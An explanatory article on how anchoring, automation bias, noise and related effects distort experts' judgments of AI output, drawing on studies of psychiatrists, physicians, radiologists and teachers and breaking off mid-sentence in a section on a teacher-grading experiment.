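# Cognitive biases in expert evaluation of AI outputs: anchoring, availability, loss aversion, endowment and fatigue

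## What experts do when they judge AI output, and when an error counts as a bias

Expert evaluation of AI output means having someone trained in the subject judge it, as when a physician reads a chatbot's answer to a clinical question or a programmer reviews code that an AI agent wrote. AI companies and researchers depend on these judgments because much AI output has no answer that a computer can check. But psychologists have spent decades documenting how irrelevant circumstances distort human judgment. Anchoring occurs when a value seen earlier shifts a later score toward it. Availability means judging how frequent or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, and the endowment effect means valuing a thing more because one owns it. Fatigue is a decline in the ability or willingness to judge well, caused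 by time or effort already spent. Much of the research on these effects predates modern AI, and some of it involves no experts.

### Four kinds of task

An expert who scores gives each piece of work a number or a grade. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists each scored the same 360 AI responses to invented mental-health messages. They rated every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including correctness, empathy and the likelihood of harm. Before scoring, they spent 90 minutes together practising on sample responses and discussing their differences. They did not know which of four models had written each response.

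Experts who choose between two outputs don't have to decide what a score of 4 means. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) showed physicians pairs of AI answers to questions that other doctors had put to OpenEvidence, a specialised medical AI tool. The physicians said which answer was better, and by how much, on accuracy and four other dimensions. The 149 physicians made 1,156 comparisons, and the median comparison took 127 seconds. Comparing whole pieces of professional work takes longer. In *GDPval*, a test that OpenAI built from real work in 44 occupations, experts needed over an hour on average for each comparison, and pairs of experts agreed 71% of the time (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025).

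In a correcting task, the expert starts from a suggested answer and changes what is wrong with it, as a radiologist does when editing a machine-drafted report. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the savings from a related workflow in which a professional reviews a model's attempt, asks for another if it falls short, and finishes the job alone if no attempt is good enough. Corrections are hard to interpret as data because a sentence that the expert checked and endorsed looks the same as one that the expert never read closely.

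Approving or rejecting is the simplest of the four tasks. For example, the maintainer of an open-source program decides whether to merge an AI agent's code change, and if they approve it, the code goes into use. A study can also combine tasks. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists judged AI-written peer reviews one comment at a time, then said whether each review as a whole was at least as good as a human reviewer's. The AI reviewers ranked in the same order on both kinds of judgment.

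Benchmarks use these verdicts as the true measure of how good a model is. Developers use them to train reward models, which learn to predict which output people prefer and then guide the main model's training. Developers also train safety filters on human labels of what is safe, and specialists' ratings inform decisions to release a product. Jafari and colleagues cite research in which about 1,000 carefully chosen examples were enough to adapt a model to a specialised task. With so few examples, the habits of two or three experts could shape a system that many people use.

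### Bias and noise

A bias is an error that leans the same way across judgments and comes from something irrelevant to the quality of the work. Noise is scatter in judgments of the same work that leans no particular way. Suppose that five experts score one report from 0 to 100, and that the report deserves a 70. Here are three panels that might do the scoring:

| Panel | Five scores | Mean | Average error | Mean squared error |
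|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 58, 64, 70, 76, 82 | 70 | 0 | 72 |
| Leaning | 76, 77, 78, 79, 80 | 78 | +8 | 66 |
| Noisy and leaning | 66, 72, 78, 84, 90 | 78 | +8 | 136 |

The last column shows the mean of the experts' squared errors. It equals the square of the average error plus the variance of the scores (64 + 2 for the leaning panel, 64 + 72 for the panel with both faults), so noise and a shared lean each add to the total. The leaning panel can look accurate because its members agree almost perfectly and nothing in their scores reveals the 8-point error. Hiring more experts with the same lean would not remove that error.

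Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'* draws the same distinction with criminal sentencing. Judges may be consistently too harsh on one type of crime, give very different sentences for the same crime, or do both. Kahneman, a psychologist who helped found the study of biases, complained in remarks published by UBS that people use "bias" for two different things, a mechanism in the mind and an average error. Under the definition above, errors count as a bias only if they lean in one direction and have an irrelevant cause.

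Noise among experts can be much larger than their employers expect. In an insurance audit described in *Decision System Engineering* (2026), executives expected two of their underwriters to set premiums about 10% apart. The typical gap was 55%, and for pairs of claims adjusters it was 43%. Experts who judge AI output can disagree as much. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), experts rated research plans that AI agents wrote with and without an added set of skills. Two experts rating the same plan differed by more, on average, than the plans with skills differed from the plans without. Detecting a modest bias in data like these requires a great many judgments.

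Consistently scoring higher or lower than other experts is not enough to count as a bias. The three psychiatrists had average ratings of 4.19, 3.76 and 3.64, and the most generous scored higher than the strictest in 52% of comparisons and lower in 15%. The gap was widest on "boundaries", or how clearly a response conveys the limits of an AI. The strictest psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 on this measure, and explained afterwards that a high mark required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not to a professional. The most generous was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and did not pose as therapy.

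Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects clinical philosophy, not error. This is persuasive for boundaries, because the stated rule predicts the scores. It is less persuasive for the other factors, because there were only three raters and the interviews came after the ratings, when people can find reasons for almost anything they did. Part of the argument also relies on the harm scales, which the paper describes in one place as running from worst (1) to best (5) and in another as rising with potential harm. Still, a difference in standards concerns the quality of the work, so it is not a bias, even when it is consistent.

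### What it takes to show a bias

A researcher who suspects a bias needs either a known right answer or random assignment of the irrelevant factor thought to cause it in order to test for it. If the right answer is known, the researcher can subtract it from each score and check whether the errors tend in one direction, and whether they do so more when the suspected factor is present.

Researchers can use random assignment to test for bias even without a right answer to compare scores against. They can give experts the same report with either 90 or 40 printed at the top, chosen at random for each expert. If the two groups' average scores differ by more than chance would explain, the number caused the difference. The experiment doesn't show which group scored the report more accurately, and to call the effect a bias, researchers must still argue that the factor they varied was irrelevant. A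 random number is irrelevant, but an earlier score from a competent colleague carries information, and moving towards it may be sensible learning.

When a factor is not randomised, it remains unclear whether a difference in experts' judgements linked to it reflects bias. Feng and colleagues randomised which side of the screen each answer appeared on and which physicians saw citations, but they could not randomise who already used OpenEvidence. About half of the physicians had accounts. OpenEvidence came out ahead among both users and non-users, but its lead was larger among users. This larger lead may reflect a bias towards a style they were used to, or users may have signed up because OpenEvidence serves their kind of practice well, in which case it would not be a bias.

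As a precaution, researchers usually hide the source of each output from graders, but the output itself can still hint at it. The GDPval graders saw no model names, yet OpenAI's models tended to use em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself as Grok.

Length, fluency and an assertive tone also sway raters. In an early study of lay raters, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told models to answer assertively. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in 2.2% of the outputs, while the researchers found them in 24.6% when they checked carefully.

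Answer keys can be wrong too, since experts usually write them. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, with solutions from the specialists who contributed them. Models were graded by comparing their final numbers with the specialists' key. At first OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra appeared to have failed several problems. The organisers went back to the specialists and learned that the original solutions contained subtle mistakes. In each of these cases, the corrected solution matched the model's answer. Astra's final score was 49 out of 50. After the last runs, the organisers also found two questions that left a convention unstated, and they widened the key to accept the conventions the models had chosen.

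If nobody had gone back to check the mismatches between the model's answers and the key, the grading errors caused by the key would all have counted against the model. This problem grows as models improve. If a key is wrong on 4 problems in 100, it causes few of the mismatches for a model that gets 40 problems wrong, but most of them for a model that gets 2 wrong. Checking mismatches also misses any mistake that the key and the model share, which could have happened in TheoPhysEval because some of its specialists had used AI tools on their own problems.

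When the answer key is doubtful, researchers can plant known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the items and see whether reviewers catch them. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a framework for testing how well people work with AI, describes adding single faults to good work by hand, after an AI told to play careless test-takers mostly kept doing the careful thing. The marker being tested was automated, but the method works equally well for human reviewers. Its limit is that the supposedly clean items may contain faults that nobody planted.

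### Separating good eyes from high standards

Once a researcher knows which items are flawed, each approval or rejection can be classified as one of four outcomes. Rejecting flawed work is a hit, and approving it is a miss. Rejecting sound work is a false alarm. Approving sound work is confusingly called a correct rejection, because the reviewer correctly rejects the idea that something is wrong.

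Signal detection theory, which grew up around tasks such as spotting faint signals, uses these boxes to separate two things that a plain error rate runs together. It pictures each item as giving the reviewer some amount of evidence that it is flawed. Flawed items give more on average, but the two distributions overlap, and the reviewer rejects whatever exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two distributions in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. With H for the hit rate, the share of flawed items that the reviewer rejects, and FA for the false-alarm rate, the share of sound items that the reviewer rejects, *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

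d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

Here z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is about 0.84. The formulas assume that both distributions have the same spread. A positive c means the reviewer wants a lot of evidence before calling work bad.

Take a reviewer who sees 100 flawed and 100 sound outputs, and rejects 80 of the flawed and 10 of the sound. Then d′ = 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12, and c = −½ (0.84 − 1.28) = 0.22. Now suppose that on another day the same reviewer catches only 60 of the 100 flaws. The false alarms show what has changed:

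| Reviewer's day | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 80 | 20 | 10 | 90 | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Wants more evidence before rejecting | 60 | 40 | 3 | 97 | 2.13 | 0.81 |
| Tells good from bad less well | 60 | 40 | 24 | 76 | 0.96 | 0.23 |

The misses double on both bad days. On the day with 3 false alarms, the reviewer can still tell good work from bad as well as ever but has become more reluctant to object. On the day with 24, the reviewer has lost much of the ability to tell them apart. A study that counts only missed errors cannot distinguish these cases, which need different remedies. Telling the reviewer to be stricter would help in the first case, but in the second it would mostly add false alarms.

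A high or low criterion can be appropriate. Someone approving software for a hospital, for example, should reject it on weaker evidence of a problem than someone approving a draft memo. A shift in the criterion is a bias when something irrelevant causes it, such as the verdict on the previous item.

A reviewer who judges only a few items may catch every flaw. The hit rate is then 1, for which z is infinite, so analysts commonly add 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of flawed items. They correct the false-alarm rate the same way, using the numbers of false alarms and flawless items.

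### How large is large

Studies of bias report their effects in different units. Cohen's d (unrelated to d′) is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures the typical distance of scores from their average. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Cohen's d lets a reader compare a study that used a 5-point scale with one that used a 100-point scale, but it depends on the standard deviation as much as on the difference between the averages. The most generous and the strictest of the psychiatrists were 0.55 points apart, with a d of 1.25. The most generous and the middle one were 0.43 points apart, but d was only 0.53, because the standard deviation was about 0.81 in this comparison and 0.44 in the first. A large d can therefore reflect either a large difference or an ordinary difference among scores that vary little.

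A difference between two percentages can be stated in percentage points or as a ratio, and the two are easy to confuse. When Feng and colleagues had physicians compare OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5 on accuracy, OpenEvidence won 45.0% of the comparisons and GPT-5.5 won 14.7%, with the rest tied. OpenEvidence therefore led by 30 percentage points, or won about three times as often. The two descriptions give the most different impressions when the starting figure is small. If a reviewer's miss rate goes from 2% to 4%, it has risen by two percentage points and has also doubled. The doubling sounds worse, but a hospital needs the percentage-point increase to work out how many more bad answers will get through, which here is 20 in every 1,000 flawed ones.

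### Three kinds of evidence

Some studies of these effects test experts judging AI output. Others test lay raters on the same task, usually crowdworkers, who are cheaper and easier to find. A third group tests experts judging something else, such as insurance risks or patients. Only the first group addresses the question directly, and its studies are often small.

Lay raters who cannot check a claim judge it mostly by how it reads, so an effect that works through surface impressions may be weaker among experts. It may be just as strong, though, if the experts are hurrying or the work is at the edge of their specialty.

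Experts judge AI output with the same training they use in their other work, but the material is different. A psychiatrist assessing a patient can draw on posture, tone and years of history, while one rating a chatbot's reply has only a few paragraphs of text. Psychiatrists' agreement is uneven even when the patient is in the room. Jafari and colleagues cite trials of the standard American diagnostic manual in which kappa, a measure of agreement that discounts chance, ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis. Cues that help experts elsewhere may also be less reliable for AI output. Clumsy writing in a colleague's report often goes with muddled thinking, but a language model can be wrong in good prose.

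Results can fail to carry over even between two studies of experts judging AI output. A first impression has much more room to decide a comparison when an expert spends two minutes on a clinical answer than when an expert spends an hour on a professional deliverable. Results also vary with the model being judged. On boundaries, the psychiatrists' ratings lay on average 0.92 points from their shared mean for GPT-5's responses and 0.76 points for Grok-4's. Both models date from 2025, and experts now judge the output of their successors.

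## Anchoring: how a value seen first pulls a later judgment

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes the best-known demonstration of anchoring. Participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number between 0 and 100. They said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. Although the number was irrelevant to the question, the median estimate was 25 in the group that got 10 and 45 in the group that got 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

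People can also anchor on a number they worked out themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median answer was 2,250 among students who saw 8×7×6×5×4×3×2×1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The right answer is 40,320. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated, but not far enough. Similarly, an expert who forms a provisional score after the first page of a long report may adjust it too little after reading the rest.

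### Measuring the pull

Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, turned the demonstration into a method of measurement. A calibration group first estimates each quantity without seeing an anchor. The researchers then use the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates as the low and high anchors for new participants. In its original form, the anchoring index uses medians:

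anchoring index = (median estimate after the high anchor − median estimate after the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

Many later researchers use means instead. The index is 0 if the anchors have no effect and 1 if the estimates are as far apart as the anchors. For the wheel of fortune, it is (45 − 25)/(65 − 10), or 0.36. If experts give a report a mean score of 5.0 after an anchor of 3 and 6.5 after an anchor of 8, the index is 1.5/5 = 0.30.

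The index depends on which anchors the researchers chose. If anchors of 0 and 10 had produced the same 1.5-point gap, the index would be 0.15. Unlike Cohen's d, the index doesn't depend on how much the scores vary.

Adding a group that sees no anchor lets us measure how much each anchor shifted the scores. If that group's mean is 6.2, the anchor of 3 lowered the mean score by 1.2 points, and the anchor of 8 raised it by only 0.3.

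### Insufficient adjustment

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor and adjust, but stop too early. Later psychologists proposed that a person checks whether the anchor is a plausible answer and, if it isn't, keeps moving away from it until a value seems plausible. Suppose an expert would accept any score from 5 to 7 for a report. The expert would work upwards from a 3 and stop at 5, but work downwards from a 9 and stop at 7. The less sure the expert is, the wider the acceptable range and the larger the effect. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) adds that people also stop early because, when unsure, they avoid answers that seem extreme.

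Some evidence supports this account. People can report each step of their adjustment when researchers ask them to. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 participants, found stronger anchoring when people had to keep something else in mind while they estimated (cognitive load).

If people adjust steadily away from an anchor, those with less time should end up closer to it. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested this in four studies with 898 participants and found no such effect. The correlation between time pressure and anchoring was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.045 to 0.086. In the fourth study, hurried participants took 4.2 seconds per answer and the others took 9.9, but the anchors affected both groups about equally. The first study is weaker evidence because its hurried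 participants reported feeling no more pressure than the others. Röseler and colleagues reject steady one-way adjustment but think people may adjust back and forth. That version could be consistent with their results, but nobody has tested it properly.

One of their side results is relevant to experts who compare outputs instead of scoring them. Anchoring disappeared when participants had to choose between two options instead of typing a number. But the study had only 60 participants, who judged quantities of the letters b and d, so it provides little evidence about comparing two reports.

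### Selective recall

According to another theory, selective accessibility, an anchor changes which facts come to mind. An expert who wonders whether a report deserves a 3 looks for reasons it might and notices an unsupported claim and a missing control group. When choosing a score, the expert easily recalls those faults and gives a low one. If the anchor had been a 9, the expert would have looked for strengths. If the theory is right, the anchor should shift the expert's written comments in the same direction as the score.

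*Hypothesis-Consistent Testing and Semantic Priming in the Anchoring Paradigm* (Mussweiler and Strack, 1999) presents the theory and four studies that support it. *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect* (Bahník and Strack, 2016) tests a less obvious prediction, that considering the anchor first should make no difference if the final question would bring the same facts to mind anyway. The results supported the theory.

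Other tests went against the selective accessibility theory. Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019), in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, could not reproduce one of its main findings. In *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value*, Bahník asked people to compare a category with an anchor and then name an example of that category. The theory predicts that they would name examples that fit the anchor, but they did not. Röseler and colleagues consider the theory falsified, and the metastudy's results also fit adjustment better.

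### Distortion of the response scale

According to Frederick and Mochon's scale distortion theory, an anchor changes how large numbers seem but not how a person sees the object being judged. After someone has thought about 15 pounds, 1,000 pounds seems like too much for a giraffe. Likewise, a 6 out of 10 seems generous to an expert who has just seen a 2, so the expert writes down a 5 while thinking as well of the report as before. If the theory is right, the anchor should not change the expert's comments or choice between two reports.

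Frederick and Mochon found that anchors on one scale usually don't affect estimates on another. They also found that an anchor shifted estimates of a camera's price by a similar amount whether people had first compared the anchor with the price of a camera or of a GPS device. Selective recall doesn't easily explain this, because facts about GPS devices are of little help in estimating a camera's price.

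But a distorted scale should recover once a person has considered other numbers on it. Bahník (2021), in *Anchoring without scale distortion*, had 512 people compare the sizes of 13 objects, such as the Eiffel Tower, with random numbers of metres from an on-screen slot machine. They estimated the sizes only after all 13 comparisons, so 12 other questions in metres separated each anchor from its estimate. Estimates still rose by 234 metres between the lowest possible anchor, 1, and the highest, 1,000, an anchoring index of about 0.23. The anchor shown for the previous object had no clear effect. Bahník concedes that participants may have remembered each anchor or treated each object as having its own scale.

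None of the three theories accounts for all of the evidence, and several mechanisms may be at work. Which one dominates affects what data evaluators can use. If anchors only distort how experts use the scale, their comments and rankings remain usable even when their scores do not, but if anchors change what experts notice, the comments are compromised too. Researchers could test which mechanism dominates by collecting comments and rankings alongside scores in an anchoring experiment.

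### Tests on experts

Northcraft and Neale (1987) ran the classic test on experts, using estate agents. The agents toured a real house and read an information packet in which the researchers had varied the listing price. In the first experiment, the agents' valuations had an anchoring index of about 0.41, compared with 0.48 for business students, so the agents' experience protected them only a little.

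*Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) reviews a series of experiments on criminal sentencing by Englich, Mussweiler and their colleagues. Participants, who included professional judges, gave longer sentences after a prosecutor, a journalist or a computer science student suggested a longer one, even when they knew that the prosecutor's demand was random. In a 2006 experiment, legal professionals set the demand themselves by rolling dice, which the researchers had loaded to total 3 or 9. Sentences averaged 5.3 months after a 3 and 7.8 months after a 9, for an anchoring index of 0.42.

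Expertise probably weakens anchoring somewhat. Bystranowski and colleagues found preliminary evidence of this in law. They also cite Orr and Guthrie's meta-analysis of negotiation experiments, *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation*, in which professional negotiators were anchored less than others, though the difference was not statistically significant. In the metastudy, people who felt they knew more about a subject were less affected. But knowledge does not always help. In *What have I just done?*, anchors shifted people's estimates of their own recent behaviour as much as those of other people's.

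Screening out the experts most prone to anchoring isn't practical yet, because existing tests cannot reliably measure an individual's susceptibility. Röseler, Weber and colleagues showed this in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, using data from more than 50,000 estimates.

### Which anchoring effects replicate

Anchoring replicates well when people consider a number and then make an estimate on the same scale. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated 13 psychological effects in 36 samples totalling 6,344 participants. They tested anchoring with four questions, including the height of Mount Everest and the population of Chicago, and anchoring was among the 10 that replicated consistently.

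The largest meta-analysis, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, covers 2,601 effect sizes and reports an average difference of 0.825 in Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d corrected for small samples. The effect stays large after adjustments for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results. But about 94% of the variation between results reflects real differences rather than chance, so the average poorly predicts the effect in any one setting.

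In law, Bystranowski and colleagues combined 29 studies with 8,549 participants. The anchoring effect was 0.58 in studies with a control group and 0.91 in those without one. The second figure is probably larger because comparing high and low anchors adds together the pull in both directions. They also found signs of publication bias. For negotiations, Orr and Guthrie found an average correlation of 0.5, which corresponds to a d of about 1.15.

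Numbers that just happen to be nearby have little or no effect on judgments. Earlier research had suggested that people would pay more for a meal at a restaurant called Studio 97 than at one called Studio 17. Shanks and colleagues (2020) ran three studies of such effects in *Do Incidental Environmental Anchors Bias Consumers’ Price Estimations?* and found no significant evidence for them. *Incidental environmental anchors*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, also records a large international replication that found an effect size of d = 0.04, compared with 0.30 in the original study. A version number in a report's file name is therefore unlikely to change the report's score.

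Anchoring is also less dependable when people say what something is worth to them. In *Replicating anchoring effects*, Collins quotes a replication by Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis in which anchors had very weak effects on how much people valued ordinary goods and no effect on how much they valued lotteries.

The evidence on whether rewarding accuracy reduces anchoring is mixed. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* associates incentives with weaker anchoring, but the metastudy found that they made little or no difference. The metastudy is stronger evidence here because it varied the incentives experimentally, whereas the studies in a meta-analysis also differ in many other ways. Anchoring is also weaker when the anchor carries less information. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* reports reduced or null effects for random numbers, and the metastudy found smaller effects for less diagnostic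 anchors.

### When moving towards the number is right

If people respond less to uninformative numbers, then some of what psychologists call anchoring may be sensible use of evidence. The argument goes as follows:

1. A competent source's score tends to be close to the right one, so it is evidence about the quality of the work.
2. The expert's own score also contains error.
3. If the two errors are independent, a suitably weighted average of the scores is more accurate, on average, than either score alone.
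4. An expert who wants to be accurate should therefore move towards the source's score.
5. So a study that finds experts moving towards a competent source's score has not yet found a bias.

The correct weight depends on precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the errors. If neither source leans high or low, the AI's score should get the weight

w = (1/σ²_AI) / (1/σ²_AI + 1/σ²_expert) = σ²_expert / (σ²_expert + σ²_AI)

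where σ is the standard deviation of each source's errors. For an expert with an error SD of 1.5 and an AI with an error SD of 1.0, w = 2.25/(2.25 + 1) ≈ 0.69. Suppose the expert would have given a report a 5 and the AI gives it an 8:

| Weight on the AI's score | Final score | SD of the error in the final score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 1.50 |
| 0.30 | 5.9 | 1.09 |
| 0.69 | 7.1 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 1.00 |

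The expert should adjust their score by more than two points. Ignoring the AI's score would be the worst policy in the table, and copying it would be worse than combining it with the expert's own.

In a simple model where the final score is a weighted average of the expert's own score and the anchor, the anchoring index equals the weight on the anchor. When experts are randomly assigned to different anchors, the groups' own scores are the same on average, so only the anchors can make their average final scores differ. An index of 0.30 would then mean that these experts gave the AI less than half the weight it deserved. This is realistic because, as Röseler and colleagues note, people in studies of advice typically give too little weight to what others tell them.

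The argument is valid, but its premises are often false. Combining the expert's judgment with the AI's helps less if they tend to make the same mistakes. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, even the best weighting has an error SD of 0.98, hardly better than the AI alone. The source may also have an interest in the outcome. Plaintiffs who ask a court for more money tend to get more. In an experiment that Bystranowski and colleagues cite, larger claims raised the awards without changing how severe people thought the harm was, so people evidently did not treat the size of a claim as evidence of harm, though one could argue that it is.

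Seeing an AI score first can make each expert more accurate but make the panel's average less accurate. If five independent experts each have an error SD of 1.5, their average has an error SD of 0.67. If all five first see the same AI score and give it a weight of 0.69, they all share its error, and the SD of their average rises to 0.72. An organisation that wants to use the AI's score would do better to collect the experts' scores without showing them the AI's, then combine them all.

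To show that anchoring is a bias, researchers can use an anchor that carries no information and make sure the experts know this. The experts should then give the anchor no weight, so any consistent effect on their judgments is an error. The dice experiment meets this standard, but the estate agent experiment doesn't, because an asking price is normally evidence of what a house is worth and the agents had no reason to think the researchers had changed it. The same problem affects any study in which researchers invent a score and tell experts that a capable AI produced it, since experts who follow the score are reasonably trusting the researchers.

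The alternative is to use a source's genuine scores and compare the weight that experts give them with the correct weight. To find the correct weight, researchers need work whose right score they know, and experts must score some of it without help. Researchers can then measure how large the experts' and the source's errors are and how far those errors coincide. Experts are biased towards the source if they give its scores more than the correct weight, and against it if they give them less. Without this comparison, even a clear effect is ambiguous. In *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh, 2020), lay crowdworkers who saw a reference reply marked 100 rated chatbot replies closer to 100, but they may have been using the reference to learn the scale.

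## Anchoring on an answer or score that the AI supplies

An expert who checks an AI's work often sees the AI's answer before forming an opinion. A radiologist may open a scan on which software has already marked a suspected tumour, and a teacher may pick up an essay that software has already graded. Two effects can then pull the expert towards the AI's answer. One is anchoring, in which seeing a value is enough to shift a judgement towards it. A 5 printed beside an essay can pull a teacher's mark towards 5 whether it came from an AI, a colleague or a roll of the dice. The other is automation bias, which means accepting a suggestion despite evidence against it because it came from a machine.

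### Separating the two effects

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later found it in medicine, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning. Experts can also make the opposite error, rejecting information because an algorithm supplied it. Five radiology societies call this algorithmic aversion in a joint statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (2024).

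A single changed answer doesn't show why the expert changed it. Suppose a radiologist correctly reads a scan as normal, sees that the AI has marked it as suspicious, and changes the verdict. The radiologist may have anchored on the AI's answer, or deferred to it because it came from a machine. Or the radiologist may have sensibly given weight to a source that is usually right but was wrong this time, in line with the precision-weighting argument.

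To separate anchoring from automation bias, researchers have to vary the score and its stated source independently. Suppose teachers grade the same essay after seeing a score of 3 or 8, attributed to either a colleague or an AI. If the anchoring index is 0.30 with the colleague label and 0.40 with the AI label, the AI label has added 0.10. Even the 0.30 isn't pure anchoring, because a colleague's score, unlike a random number, is evidence about the essay.

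Many experiments on AI suggestions vary only whether the suggestion is correct, so they measure the combined effect of the suggested value, its source and any reasonable trust experts place in the suggestion.

### How far wrong suggestions pull experts

Sánchez considers a mammography experiment the clearest estimate of this combined effect. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for findings in breast images. The researchers chose a category to show beside each mammogram and presented it as an AI's suggestion. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

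| Radiologists' experience | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The group sizes come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release by the journal's publisher, RSNA. The release also says that the most experienced radiologists had worked for more than 15 years on average.

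The gaps of 37 to 60 percentage points in the table don't measure how much harm the wrong suggestions did, because the radiologists never graded the mammograms without a suggestion. The gaps probably combine gains in accuracy from right suggestions with losses from wrong ones, and the mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder to begin with. Sánchez also points out that systems in clinical use make far fewer than 12 errors in 40, and that no patient's care depended on the answers.

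A Swedish experiment shows how much difference an unaided baseline can make. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) asked 259 primary care physicians and medical students to judge from 21 photographs whether each eardrum was normal, acutely infected or had fluid behind it. Straight afterwards, the participants diagnosed the same images in a new order, with probabilities attributed to an invented AI. These probabilities favoured the right diagnosis for 18 images and a wrong one for three.

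With the AI's suggestions in view, participants were right 83% of the time on the 18 images and 25% of the time on the other three, a gap of 58 points. But they had already found the three images harder. Without the AI, they had been right 67% of the time on the 18 and 41% of the time on the three. So 26 of the 58 points came from the images themselves, 16 from the help that right suggestions gave and only 16 from the damage that wrong ones did. (The paper's tally of individual decisions implies 78% instead of 83%, which would shrink the help but not the damage.)

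Participants had made 322 correct diagnoses of the three images on their own, but after seeing the AI's wrong suggestion they changed 174 of those diagnoses (54%) to an incorrect one. Some of these changes might have happened anyway, since people don't always answer a hard question the same way twice, and no group answered twice without the AI. Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75%, because the AI was right about six images in every seven.

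Wrong suggestions also mislead experts who have to write out their reasoning. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI literacy, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of them, chosen at random, got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

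Physicians who did not know which group each answer came from scored the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones.

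These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors did not lower scores on the other three, the raw gap of 11.6 points corresponds to a gap of about 23 points on the cases with errors. A summary of the trial in NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who did was probably even larger.

The trial has no group that worked without AI, so part of the gap may be the benefit of good advice. It is also unclear whether automation bias caused the gap, despite the paper's title, because plausible reasons given with a recommendation may persuade a physician who has no special respect for machines. The trial has no untrained group either, so it can't show whether training helps. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial with 72 AI-trained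 physicians, tested a different remedy.

Experts can also go wrong when the AI marks nothing. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues (2026), in which ten readers from Britain's breast-screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI had missed, the median hit rate fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. An unmarked scan contains no number or finding to anchor on, so this result fits over-reliance on the AI better than anchoring. The group of readers was small, and the researchers had deliberately filled the set of cases with AI errors.

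### Whether the AI label matters

None of these experiments shows whether a wrong suggestion from a colleague would have done the same damage. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed each of 1,339 Greek schoolteachers one student's exercise with a suggested score of 5 out of 10, attributed at random to either a colleague or an AI grading system. A list marked each of the student's five answers as right or wrong, so teachers could easily work out the fair score. It was 8 for some teachers, which made the 5 too harsh, and 2 for the others, which made it too lenient.

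The teachers then gave their own score, and the researchers measured its distance from the fair one. Since the suggested score was always three points off, dividing the average distance by three gives the share of the original error that the teachers left standing:

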